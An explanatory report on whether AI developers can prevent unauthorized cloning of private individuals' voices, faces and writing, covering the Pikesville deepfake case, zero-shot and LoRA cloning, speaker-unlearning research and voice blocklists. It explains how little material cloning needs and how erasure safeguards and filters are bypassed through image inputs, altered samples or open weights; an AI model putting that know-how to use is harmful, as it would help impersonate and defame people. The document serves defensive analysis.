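# Can AI Developers Technically Prevent the Unauthorized Cloning of Private Individuals?

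## How a person is cloned, and where a developer could step in

Cloning a person means using a generative model to imitate their voice, appearance or writing convincingly. Companies sell the technology for telephone assistants, narration and spoken translation, and today's voice models need only a few seconds of recorded speech. The same models can copy people without their consent. The models' developers are among the few who could stop this before a copy is made, but how much they can prevent depends on how the copying works and which part of it runs on their own machines.

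The best documented case of a clone made to ruin an ordinary person comes from Baltimore County, Maryland. On 17 January 2024 a fake recording began to spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. According to an account that a prosecutor later read out in court, reported in *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had opened an account on a voice-cloning website, paid for a subscription and uploaded audio of a private conversation he had had with Eiswert in the principal's office the year before. Two teachers received the clip by email, and about half an hour later it was on social media. A forensic analyst found traces of AI generation and background noise that someone had added to make the clip more believable.

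Eiswert told detectives the same day that the recording was fake and that he suspected Darien, whose contract was not going to be renewed. The school system removed him as principal at once all the same. Angry callers swamped the front desk, and Newsday reported that police patrolled his home after threats. In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, which concedes that prosecutors have enough evidence without admitting guilt, to one misdemeanour count of disturbing school operations. The judge gave him four months in jail. Eiswert, by then principal of a middle school in the same county, had also sued the school system and Darien. That suit ended in a settlement, and according to The Banner the court records do not give its terms. (Darien is now serving twenty years in federal prison, but for separate crimes against children, as WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced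 for child exploitation crimes* (2026) sets out.)

The website's operator had a customer's account, his payment and a recording of another man's voice. The operator could not have told from the audio alone whose voice it was, or that the man had not agreed to have it cloned.

Darien copied a voice, whereas a likeness clone copies a face or body in still pictures or video. A clone of someone's writing and personality produces messages, posts or chatbot replies worded as the person would word them. Strangers can find photographs of most people to use as raw material, but recorded conversations and private messages are more likely to be held by colleagues, friends and former partners.

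### Copying from a sample

Zero-shot cloning imitates a person from a reference recording that the user supplies at the moment of use, with no further training. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes every stage of the process for one example, a small speech model from the company Zyphra. A network called the speaker encoder reduces the recording to a list of 192 numbers, known as the embedding. The embedding takes up one position in the sequence that the main model processes, alongside the text to speak. The main model then generates fifteen sets of audio codes for each second of speech, and a decoder turns the codes into audio. Given a different embedding, the model speaks the same text in a different voice.

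A model can copy someone who does not appear in its training data because of how engineers train the encoder. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) describes an encoder trained only to tell speakers apart. Training pulled embeddings of the same speaker together and pushed those of different speakers away from each other, and a speech generator could use these embeddings directly. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the necessary sample at three seconds. It points out that the usual way to make a model forget someone, undoing the influence of that person's training data, does not solve the problem because there may be no such data.

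Some systems compress the sample into one embedding, while others place the reference speech and its transcript before the new text and let the model continue in the same voice (*Confucius4-TTS*, 2026). Other models take the raw audio without a transcript. These differences matter little for safeguards, since a developer who receives a recording can always run a separate encoder over it. In *Alania-2*, a report on a Turkish speech system that their company sells, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found that speaker similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with twenty to thirty seconds, but that the speech broke down with a minute or more.

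Image generators that accept a reference photograph work in broadly the same way, using the photograph, or an embedding of the face in it, to guide the image they produce.

### Telling whether two samples match

Speaker similarity is usually the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As a simplified example, suppose an encoder gives (3, 4, 0) for a woman recorded on Monday, (4, 3, 0) for the same woman on Tuesday, and (3, 0, 4) for a stranger. Each embedding has length 5. The similarity between the woman's two recordings is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, and the similarity between her Monday recording and the stranger's is (9 + 0 + 0) / 25 = 0.36.

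Verification, or 1:1 comparison, checks whether two samples come from the same person. The software computes their similarity and accepts the pair if it clears a threshold. Saygili and colleagues set theirs at 0.45. At that setting the invented stranger fails against Monday's recording but passes against Tuesday's, since (12 + 0 + 0) / 25 = 0.48, which produces a false match. A higher threshold would prevent it but would also reject more genuine speakers on a bad day. In tests on 13 speakers, the 0.45 threshold wrongly accepted 0.45% of 2,460 pairs of different people, or about eleven pairs. The company also reports that it rejects 0.5% of genuine readings, but a single rejection among the 84 genuine pairs would already be 1.2%, so this figure can only be an estimate and deserves less trust than the first.

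Identification, or 1:N search, means finding which person in a register of N people, if any, a sample comes from. The sample is compared with every person in the register, so the expected number of false matches grows with N. At a false match rate of 0.45%, a search of 1,000 people would produce four or five false matches on average.

Similarity scores from different encoders can't be compared directly, because each encoder may score the same pair of recordings differently. A 0.65 from one system and a 0.80 from another therefore don't show which clone is better. Speaking style also affects the score. In Alania-2, a style instruction alone lowered a voice's similarity to its own plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80.

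Clones nonetheless score very well on this measure. Clark and colleagues compared reference samples with a second real recording of the same speaker and got an average of 73.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their model's clones scored 81.2, which means the encoder rated them closer to the sample than the speaker's own second recording. That score was inflated because Clark and colleagues had tuned the model using the same similarity network that later graded it. On recordings made in everyday conditions, real speech scored slightly higher than the clones, 79.3 to 77.3. Even so, a check that only compares a clip with a stored sample cannot tell the speaker from a good clone.

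### Training a copy

Fine-tuning takes longer than steering an unchanged model with a sample, but it gives a closer match. The user trains the model further on material from one person. Retraining all of a large model is expensive, so most people who make clones this way use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed for language models (*LoRA*, 2021).

A model's weights are mostly big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

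W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. B starts as all zeros, so W' equals W until training changes B.

A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 32, B and A each hold 1,024 × 32 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, a sixteenth of the original. In general, a d × d matrix at rank r goes from d² trainable parameters to 2rd (*BaRA*, 2026). The saving grows with the size of the model. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

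The values 1,024 and 32 come from Alania-2. Its main network has a width of 1,024, and the small files it uses for closer voice clones, called adapters, have a rank of 32. Each adapter needs one to five minutes of speech and trains in about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. Across four consenting speakers, clones made with adapters had an average similarity of 0.770 to a held-out recording of the same person, compared with 0.651 for zero-shot clones. The vendor reported these results and the sample is small, but the gap is well above the differences of about 0.05 that Saygili and colleagues warn against reading too much into.

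Cloning a face takes just as little. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found tutorials and model descriptions that list the requirements as about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The paper also counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people on one website, most of them LoRA adapters.

### Copying by instruction

Copying someone's writing style may require no special tools. A user can paste a batch of the person's messages into a language model and ask for a reply in the same style. The messages become part of the text the model continues, so its weights don't change and there is no adapter to find or delete after the conversation ends. A user with a large archive of messages could fine-tune a model on them instead, but often has little reason to.

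This gives a developer fewer places to step in than with voices. Voice cloning is a distinct product, and the developer can add a check at the upload step. Imitating a writing style, however, is an ordinary use of a language model, and a request for a parody, a ghostwritten speech or letters in the style of a late grandmother looks much like a request for a forgery.

### Three places to act

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can see the account, the payment, the reference sample, the script and the finished output, and can quickly change the rules for everybody. It could refuse the sample, demand proof of consent, mark the output, close the account or withdraw cloning altogether. But it doesn't know who is in the sample or whether they agreed. Price is no obstacle to misuse. Mistral, which launched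 its Voxtral speech model in *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), charges 1.6 cents per thousand characters, or roughly a minute of speech.

A fine-tuning service trains a model on files that the customer uploads. The operator holds the whole training set, so it has more information about the person being cloned than a three-second clip provides. It may also keep the fine-tuned model. Alania-2's adapters stay on the company's servers, and every request for a fine-tuned voice must specify its adapter, so the company could trace a clone to a customer and delete it. This works only as long as customers cannot download the adapter.

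A developer that releases a model's weights has to make all its choices before release. Hawkins and colleagues describe such models as ones users can run and modify on a local device without the developer's oversight. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with the model. The developer still decides what to publish. Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini's weights and training code along with software that includes the speaker encoder, and the model generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. Mistral's downloadable Voxtral comes with several ready-made reference voices, while its hosted version lets users record their own.

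However, others may be able to add a cloning feature that a developer left out. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video-and-sound model that originally gave users no control over whose voice spoke. After one small addition and a short round of training, the model matched target speakers' voices more closely than five dedicated cloning systems did in a test with 30 speakers.

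Different companies can fill these roles. A cloning website can run its own model or another developer's open-weight model. If it uses another developer's model, the website's operator sees the uploads but the model's developer does not.

### Who is private, and what "prevent" could mean

A private individual is a person with no public role, whom a developer cannot be expected to know by name, face or voice. The boundary is blurred, since a teacher may be known to a thousand families but few other people. Eiswert had worked in Baltimore County schools for 27 years, but he would not have been on any company's list of well-known voices. Hawkins and colleagues found a likeness model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" although the person it depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For safeguards, the useful test is whether the developer can recognise the person, so someone with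 a modest following or a local reputation counts as private even if plenty of people would know them in the street.

In its strongest sense, "prevent" means that nobody can make the clone at all. A hosted service can come close to that for its own users by not offering cloning, but it cannot control models already on other people's computers. A weaker aim is to make cloning take more time, money, skill or lying than the offender will put in. That could help a good deal against someone like Darien, who bought a subscription and uploaded a file, but much less against someone who can train an adapter at home.

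Finally, developers could make clones traceable, so that investigators can show that a clip is synthetic and find out who made it. That would have helped in the Pikesville case. Police arrested Darien more than three months after the recording appeared, and needed nine months to get into the phone that led them to the cloning website, where he had been a paying customer from the start. A quick trace might have cleared Eiswert within days, though the school system would already have removed him from his job.

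## Removing one person from what a model can imitate

Keeping most private individuals' recordings or photographs out of a model's training data does almost nothing to stop the model from imitating them, because zero-shot cloning copies a person from a reference sample supplied when the clone is made.

### Training without the person

Kim and colleagues found that removing people's recordings from the training data did little to stop a model from imitating their voices. They trained VoiceBox, a speech model that Meta designed, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. Then they trained it again from scratch without ten of those people. They gave both versions three-second samples of the ten and had them speak new sentences in those voices. The clones' average similarity to the samples was 0.708 for the first version and 0.687 for the second.

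On the same scale, two real recordings of one person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09. So a model that had never processed any audio of the ten people still produced imitations about as close to their voices as a second real recording would be. Further training the original model on everybody else's speech did no better at preventing imitation, with a score of 0.675. People may have good legal grounds to demand the deletion of their recordings, for example under the EU's data protection regulation, but deletion does not stop models from copying their voices.

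### Retraining the model to miss a voice

Developers have to change how the model responds to the sample, which researchers call speaker unlearning. The first methods Kim and colleagues tried worked badly. Running the training in reverse on the ten protected speakers lowered the similarity to their voices to 0.402, but it also lowered the similarity of everyone else's clones from 0.649 to 0.437. Pushing the model's output for protected voices as far as possible from what it used to produce lowered similarity to 0.179, but mostly by producing noise, and speech recognition software got 47% of the words wrong. A consistent disguise, such as a raised pitch, would not work either, because a user could lower the pitch again.

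The proposed solution, teacher-guided unlearning, relies on how VoiceBox behaves without reference audio. The model starts from random noise and turns it into speech in small steps, guided by the text and the reference audio. Without the audio, it still speaks the text, but the voice depends on the starting noise and so varies from run to run.

Training uses two copies of the model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that changes. When a training example comes from a protected speaker, the teacher receives only the text and generates speech in a random voice. The student receives the same text and the speaker's recording, and training moves its output towards the teacher's. After enough examples, the student responds to that speaker's recordings much as if it had received no recording. When an example comes from anyone else, the student trains in VoiceBox's usual way, on the person's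 real speech.

The two aims share one loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = λ · L_others + (1 − λ) · L_protected, with λ = 0.2

At each step from noise to speech, the model predicts which direction to move, and both terms measure the squared difference between that prediction and the direction that leads to the target. In L_others the target is the speaker's real speech, and in L_protected it is the random-voice speech from the teacher. With λ at 0.2, an error on a protected voice counts four times as much as an error on another voice. Training took 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model.

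Similarity to the ten protected voices fell from 0.708 to 0.169, which is at the high end of what two strangers score. For clones of other people, similarity fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and the share of wrong words rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. Kim and colleagues also asked 25 listeners to rate how much the output resembled the protected speaker on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average dropped from 4.44 to 1.28. A simpler variant, which used real recordings of other people as the targets, protected the ten nearly as well (0.194) but lowered similarity for everyone else's clones to 0.523.

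The most important result for private individuals involves a speaker whose voice was not in the training data. The method cut similarity to that voice from 0.678 to 0.186. This result covers only one person, but it shows that a developer can remove a model's ability to copy a voice it never trained on, if someone supplies recordings of that voice.

### Steering without training

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) proposes TruS, a method that requires no training. It is built on F5-TTS, an open-source speech model, and intervenes while the model is generating.

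A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The operator first runs recordings of 30 ordinary speakers through the model and averages their activations at each layer and each step. Call this average P. One recording of the protected person gives a corresponding set of activations, X. The direction from the average speaker to this speaker is

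S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

where ‖X − P‖ is the length of the difference, so that S has length 1. TruS then takes out the part of X that lies along this direction:

X′ = X − α (X · S) S

The product X · S measures how much of X lies along S, and α sets how much of that part the formula subtracts. At α = 1, it subtracts exactly that part. Lee and colleagues used α = 1.2, which subtracts 20% more.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with P = (1, 2) and X = (5, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so S = (1, 0) and X · S = 5. The steered activation is (5 − 1.2 × 5, 2) = (−1, 2). The first number, which set this speaker apart, has moved from 5 to −1, past the average of 1, while the second, which might carry the words or the emotion, has not changed. In practice the separation is less clean, so TruS steers only at the layers and steps where the speaker differs most from the average. Steering at every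 layer lowered similarity slightly further, from 0.477 to 0.462, but raised the share of wrong words from 3.25% to 3.71%.

TruS reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in F5-TTS's training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. Whether the model has trained on the person evidently makes little difference, and TruS can start from one recording.

But the protection is partial. Lee and colleagues used a different encoder from Kim and colleagues, so 0.477 and 0.169 cannot be compared directly. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt Kim and colleagues' simpler variant on F5-TTS, its output scored 0.106 for similarity to the protected voices, which is presumably about what an unrelated voice scores. TruS moves the output roughly a third of the way from a full clone to that level. Lee and colleagues report no listening test, so it is unclear whether a friend on the telephone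 would still mistake the result for the real person.

### The same method on three models

Lee and colleagues also rebuilt teacher-guided unlearning on F5-TTS, using the code its inventors had released. It took 430 hours on two professional graphics cards and reduced similarity only to 0.510. It also damaged other people's clones far more than it had on VoiceBox.

In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, a third group (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the method to a model called StyleTTS2 and varied the number of protected speakers. In the table below, only the change within a row is meaningful.

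| Model and team | Protected speakers | Similarity to protected voices | Similarity to other voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, Kim and colleagues | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| F5-TTS, Lee and colleagues | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| StyleTTS2, Lertpetchpun and colleagues | 1 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| StyleTTS2, same team | 15 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.81 |
| StyleTTS2, same team | 100 | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.79 |

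Neither later team came close to the original result. Both were comparing the method with one of their own, so their results call for some caution, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only one component of their model. Still, a developer who adopted teacher-guided unlearning today could not count on matching the VoiceBox figures.

Methods based on retraining appear able to protect people outside the training data, although Lee and colleagues write that they cannot. Kim and colleagues' test on one such speaker contradicts that claim, and so do the StyleTTS2 experiments, where outsiders were easier to protect. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measured how often a clone of an unprotected speaker matched that speaker's sample better than a clone of a protected speaker matched theirs, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. With 15 protected speakers, the method scored 0.66 when they came from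 the training data and 0.76 when they did not. This result favors private individuals, who are less likely than celebrities to be in the data.

### From ten people to millions

Results for ten speakers are very weak evidence about protecting millions. Kim and colleagues got similar protection with one, three and ten speakers, but ten is only about one in 700 of the speakers in their data. With 100 protected speakers on StyleTTS2, the score in the test just described dropped to 0.53, so the retrained model treated protected voices almost the same as others. The best variant scored 0.64, but it garbled more words in everybody's speech. If one in a thousand Maryland residents asked for protection, the list would hold about 6,000 people, sixty times as many as in the largest test.

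Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to crowding in the space of voices, where pushing the output away from one protected speaker can push it towards another. They found that output for one protected person usually strongly resembled someone else on the list. This is limited evidence for crowding, because the unmodified model scored almost as high on the same measure, and the closest match among 99 people will tend to be close whatever the model does.

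Removal requests also arrive one at a time. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the original researchers, found that when existing methods removed a new speaker, the model could again imitate the speakers removed earlier. The part of the training that preserves other people's voices causes this, because a model that can imitate strangers can also imitate a previously removed speaker unless something in the training keeps suppressing that voice. The developer could include all earlier speakers in every new round, but would then have to keep the recordings of the people who had asked to be forgotten, and each round would take longer than the last.

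Their own fix changes only the weights that matter most for the new speaker in each round, and removes any movement along directions used in earlier rounds from every update. It requires no old recordings. After five consecutive requests, similarity to every protected voice was below 0.18, though five requests is only a start.

TruS avoids the sequence problem because it changes no weights. A new request only adds an entry to the pool of people who have opted out. The drawback is that, at the time of use, software has to recognise when an uploaded sample belongs to someone in the pool. Lee and colleagues did not test this step. They report the unmodified model's scores for ordinary speakers, which assumes that the recogniser never mistakes an ordinary customer for a protected person.

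Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that replaced the uploaded sample with a different voice whenever it looked too much like a protected one. With a single person on the list, the similarity between ordinary users' clones and their own samples fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same level as for the protected person. When the system was told in advance which voices were protected, ordinary users stayed at 0.87, so the drop came from mistaking their voices for the protected one. These mistakes multiply as the list grows. A service that does recognise a protected voice can also refuse the upload, which protects the person better than producing a clone that is a third of the way to sounding like somebody else.

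### Sound-alikes and altered samples

Someone who wants to use the service may sound much like a protected person. Kim and colleagues tested this with recordings of ordinary speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a protected speaker. After the retraining, the score for clones of these people fell from 0.637 to 0.622, hardly worse than average. But two recordings of the same person score 0.66, well above 0.40, so the test does not show what would happen to close relatives who sound alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could stop others with similar voices from using the technology. TruS relies on a recogniser to identify protected voices, and any threshold strict enough to catch every recording of the protected person will catch some relatives too.

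Neither team tested what happens when a user alters the sample before uploading it. Kim and colleagues set aside about five minutes of each protected speaker's audio for testing, so the sentences were new to the model but came from the same collection of recordings. Someone trying to copy a former partner's voice might have a noisy voicemail, or might alter the recording on purpose. For both methods, it is unknown how much a sample can differ from the training examples before the protection fails and the model produces a clone that still sounds like the person.

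Both also work only if someone requests them. Eiswert would have had to send his voice to the cloning website and its competitors before January 2024, in case a colleague later wanted to ruin him.

### Names and faces

Research on image models began with people the models can draw by name. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) erased eight celebrities, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open-weight image generator. They compared the model's internal representations of prompts with and without a celebrity's name. The difference gives a direction for that name, much like S in TruS, and during generation their method subtracts the part of the prompt's representation that lies along it. Faces drawn for the erased name then had an average similarity of 0.160 to the faces the model drew before. For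 comparable celebrities, such as Natalie Portman when the target was Scarlett Johansson, the figure was 0.760.

Every step of this process requires the model to already link the person's name to their face. If someone asked for a portrait of an unknown school principal by name, the model would draw an invented man, so there would be no link to remove. Shivam and colleagues encounter a milder form of this problem with some of their celebrities, whom the unmodified model draws so inconsistently that, as they point out, removing them proves little. An abuser who wants a picture of a private individual would supply photographs instead of a name.

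Erasure by name also tends to fail when the subject is supplied through an image instead of a word. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods on everyday categories such as aeroplanes. With ordinary prompts, the erased object appeared in 15% to 27% of images, compared with 96% before erasure. When testers with full access to the model supplied the object using information taken from a picture, it often appeared in more than 90% of images. They conclude that the methods mostly break the connection between word and image but leave the model able to draw the object. They did not test people, but there is little reason to expect different results for faces.

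Newer work therefore targets the face itself. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, studied Arc2Face, an image generator that takes a face embedding instead of a text prompt. An erasure method built for prompts lowered similarity to the protected person only from 0.78 to 0.59. Their own method retrains about 4% of the weights so that the protected embedding produces someone else's face. It lowered similarity to 0.31, while similarity for other people's faces fell from 0.75 to 0.72. The substitute has to be moderately different from the protected person, because a face that is too similar hardly changes the output and one that is too different distorts it. The substitute is also a real person from the same photo collection, so the method steers the protected person's pictures towards someone who never agreed to this. They repeated the experiment for 50 people,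 but each time from a fresh copy of the model, so the results don't show how well the method would work for 50 removals in one model.

The method in *IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) needs only one photograph of the person and no name. It retrains the image encoder, the part that turns the reference photograph into numbers, and leaves the rest of the generator alone. After the researchers removed five people, the generated faces scored 0.02 against the photographs used for the removal and 0.15 against other photographs of the same five. Clones of everyone else still scored 0.53. A cruder version of the method, also applied to five people, lowered everyone else's score to 0.01, leaving a portrait generator that could not reproduce anybody.

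The retrained encoder also worked in a second generator without further training, so a company could install the protection in several products. But someone running the generator at home has no reason to install it.

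## Recognising protected people among everyone else

Services usually use a blocklist to recognise and refuse samples of protected people. The service stores an embedding of each person it must not clone, computes an embedding of each sample a customer uploads, and compares it with every embedding on the list. If any similarity score exceeds the threshold, the service rejects the upload.

ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, keeps a list of "no-go voices" to block clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures, according to its help page, *What are No-Go Voices?*. The company's *An update on our preparation for elections* says the list covers hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. On the help page, ElevenLabs writes that it is evaluating more voices, but it gives no error rates.

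Such a list is practical for famous people because it is short. A company can also take a senator's voice from television without asking anyone, and few customers have an honest reason to upload that voice.

### How mistakes grow with the list

Call the false match rate f and the number of people on the list N. If the comparisons are independent, an upload from outside the list passes one comparison with probability 1 − f, and passes all of them with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that the service wrongly blocks it is therefore

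P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

While N × f is small, P is roughly equal to it.

| People on the list | Innocent uploads blocked if f is one in a million | f needed to keep wrong blocks to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 1 in a billion |

Even in the first row, most refusals would be mistaken. If one upload in 10,000 is a real attempt to copy someone on a list of 1,000, then out of a million uploads the service would catch at most 100 real attempts and refuse about 1,000 innocent customers. A company could manage this by letting people appeal. With ten million people on the list, the average innocent upload would match ten of them, and the service would have to refuse almost every upload.

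Real comparisons are not fully independent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition systems, warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the formula is wrong for some search software. Some systems adjust each score according to who else is in the register, and others never run N separate comparisons. Some of these systems keep false alarms steady as the register grows.

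That steadiness probably means the system misses more of the people it should recognise. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews work indicating that a larger face register is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, while the scores of true matches hardly change. To keep false alarms down, the system must then require a higher score, which fewer true matches will reach.

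### How accurate face and voice systems are

A false match rate of one in a million is ordinary for face recognition, and NIST uses it as the default setting when it tests software on pairs of photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* summarises the March 2026 results, in which a system ranked slightly above the middle missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs at that setting.

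NIST also tests 1:N searches, the largest against 12 million identities. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software had ranked first in that test, but it did not publish error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives older figures for NEC's software, which missed 0.15% of enrolled people while raising a false alarm in one search in a thousand. A blocklist with those error rates would be usable if they held for a register of the necessary size.

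NIST's results might not hold for the photographs that abusers have. NIST mostly uses posed pictures such as mugshots and visa portraits, whereas someone cloning a former classmate may have a few snapshots from a party. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes an experiment on a harder collection of images, in which accuracy clearly declined as the researchers added between 1,000 and 10,000 strangers to a register of 202 people.

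Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In its demographic tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the register raise a false alarm. This implies a false match rate of 6.3 in 100 million. At that rate, a register could hold about 160,000 such women before the rate of wrong blocks passed 1%. For one algorithm, the implied rate for West African women at the same threshold was about 60 times higher, so the limit for them would be about 2,700. A service could set the threshold to suit the worst-affected group, as NIST advises, but it would then miss more protected people in every group.

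Voice recognition is much further than face recognition from the accuracy that a long list of protected people requires. Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) puts the best recent models below 1% on VoxCeleb, a standard collection of celebrity interviews. So a good voice model and a middling face model both miss about one true match in a hundred, but the voice model makes roughly ten thousand times as many false matches. The two tests use very different material, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

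At a false match rate of 1%, a list of 500 voices would block more than 99% of innocent uploads. To wrongly block only 1% of them, the service would need a false match rate of about one in 50,000, and it would then miss more of the people on its list. The increase in misses depends partly on who those people are. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), a baseline system that had to identify 75 enrolled speakers and reject everyone else caught between 76.2% and 91.5% of them, depending on which 75 people the researchers enrolled.

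Voice researchers have not tested software on anything near the 12 million identities in NIST's face searches. *VoxBlink2* (2024) describes its test as the first with more than ten thousand speakers in which the software must identify enrolled people and reject everyone else.

### A thousand voice actors

Kato's own experiment, from July 2026, is close to a test of a voice blocklist of a thousand people. Kato collected demo recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, mostly from their agencies' websites, and cut about 63 hours of audio into 56,568 clips of three to four seconds. Kato then turned the clips into embeddings with eight speaker encoders and checked whether each clip's closest match came from the same actor.

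The best combination of encoders, with a scoring method trained on other actors' voices, chose the wrong actor for 2.6% of clips in a group of 497 actors. That figure understates the error a service would see, because the matching clip could come from the same recording. When Kato allowed only matches from a different recording, as would be the case when a stranger uploads something new, the error rose to 13.0%. Kato calls this a floor because moving the threshold cannot change which actor is the closest match, and more elaborate scoring methods failed to lower it. An encoder trained specifically on Japanese voice actors reduced the first error rate to 1.4%, but its error across separate recordings was 13.9%, no better than the combination's.

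In both of those tests, the correct match was always on the list, but most people checked against a blocklist are not on it. Kato tested that case with 65 freelance actors who were missing from a register of about 1,100. Two voice-cloning systems copied each actor, and Kato compared the clones with the register, using a threshold set by the equal error rate on real speech. With a general encoder trained on English speech, 46% of one system's clones and 54% of the other's wrongly matched an enrolled actor. With an encoder trained on voice actors, the figures were 18% and 14%.

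The freelancers' real recordings did about as badly, with 49% matching an enrolled actor on the general encoder and 17.5% on the specialised one. This result matters more for a blocklist, since customers normally upload real speech. It also shows that the false matches occurred because the outsiders' voices were close to voices on the list, not because of the cloning. Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, with no real person as the model, and 12% to 17% of them matched an enrolled actor.

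These figures can be used to check the formula. With the general encoder, an outsider's clone cleared the threshold for about five enrolled actors on average. If the errors had been independent, about 99% of the clones would have matched at least one actor, but only about half did. Evidently, some voices resemble many people on the list and others resemble none. The formula therefore overstates how many customers would be turned away with a long list, but it doesn't show that the same customers would probably be turned away repeatedly.

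Kato also measured how often the register failed to catch clones of people who were on it. The general encoder missed 32% of clones made with Seed-VC, and the specialised one missed 18%. Synthetic speech occupies a slightly different part of the embedding space from real speech, so a threshold chosen for real recordings can be too strict for clones. This problem matters more for checking a service's output, or clips found online, than for checking uploads.

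Raising the general encoder's match threshold reduced the share of Seed-VC clones matched to the wrong actor from 19.0% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share correctly recognised from 68.2% to 14.2%. The specialised encoder still recognised 57.1% at a similarly strict setting, with almost no wrong matches. It also removed most of the difference between the sexes, confusing 2.1% of women's clips and 2.9% of men's, whereas the general encoder had confused 24.5% and 6.3%. Choosing an encoder that suits the customers matters a great deal, but a service open to the whole world would need one that suits every language and style of speech.

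Voice actors are probably harder to recognise than the general public. They perform narration, dialogue and cartoon characters, so one actor's clips can differ as much as the clips of two ordinary people. Kato compared them with volunteers who had recorded sentences for a public Japanese speech collection, and the software's error rates were about two to six times higher for the actors. Part of that gap may exist because each volunteer used their own device, and the sound of the microphone would have helped the software tell them apart.

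A private individual's voice also varies with speaking style. Kato cites a separate test of ten voice actors in which the equal error rate was 2.6% when both clips were in the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed. People who join a register will most likely read a few sentences calmly into a phone. An abuser may have a recording of them shouting, whispering or crying, and no large test has measured how often a register would miss such recordings.

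### Asking people to decide

Kato recommends that software pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. In one test, setting aside the least certain half of the clips reduced the general encoder's errors from 13.3% to 4.4%. But reviewers would then have to judge half of the cases, and they probably wouldn't judge them well.

In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgments about whether two recordings came from the same person. Given two real recordings of one speaker, they answered "different" 31% of the time. Given real recordings of two speakers of the same sex, age group and accent group, they answered "same" 26% of the time. When one recording was a clone of the speaker in the other, they answered "different" 41% of the time.

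A reviewer judging by ear would therefore turn away some honest customers and let some abusers through. The 41% figure also means that an encoder may flag a clone that many listeners wouldn't take for the person.

All 100 speakers in VIPBench were celebrities, recorded in interviews and podcasts. Listeners did not correctly name the speaker in 78% of the trials, so the results may be a fair guide to how strangers judge private individuals' voices. They are a poor guide to how a mother or a colleague would judge one, and they don't show how convincing a clone made from a poor-quality voice message would be.

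### The register itself

Protecting everyone with a blocklist would require a biometric register of everyone. Such registers are possible, since India's Aadhaar identity system holds biometric data, including face images, on more than 1.4 billion people. But Aadhaar belongs to a state, and a register against cloning would have to be available to every company that offers cloning, either as a copy or through a shared search service.

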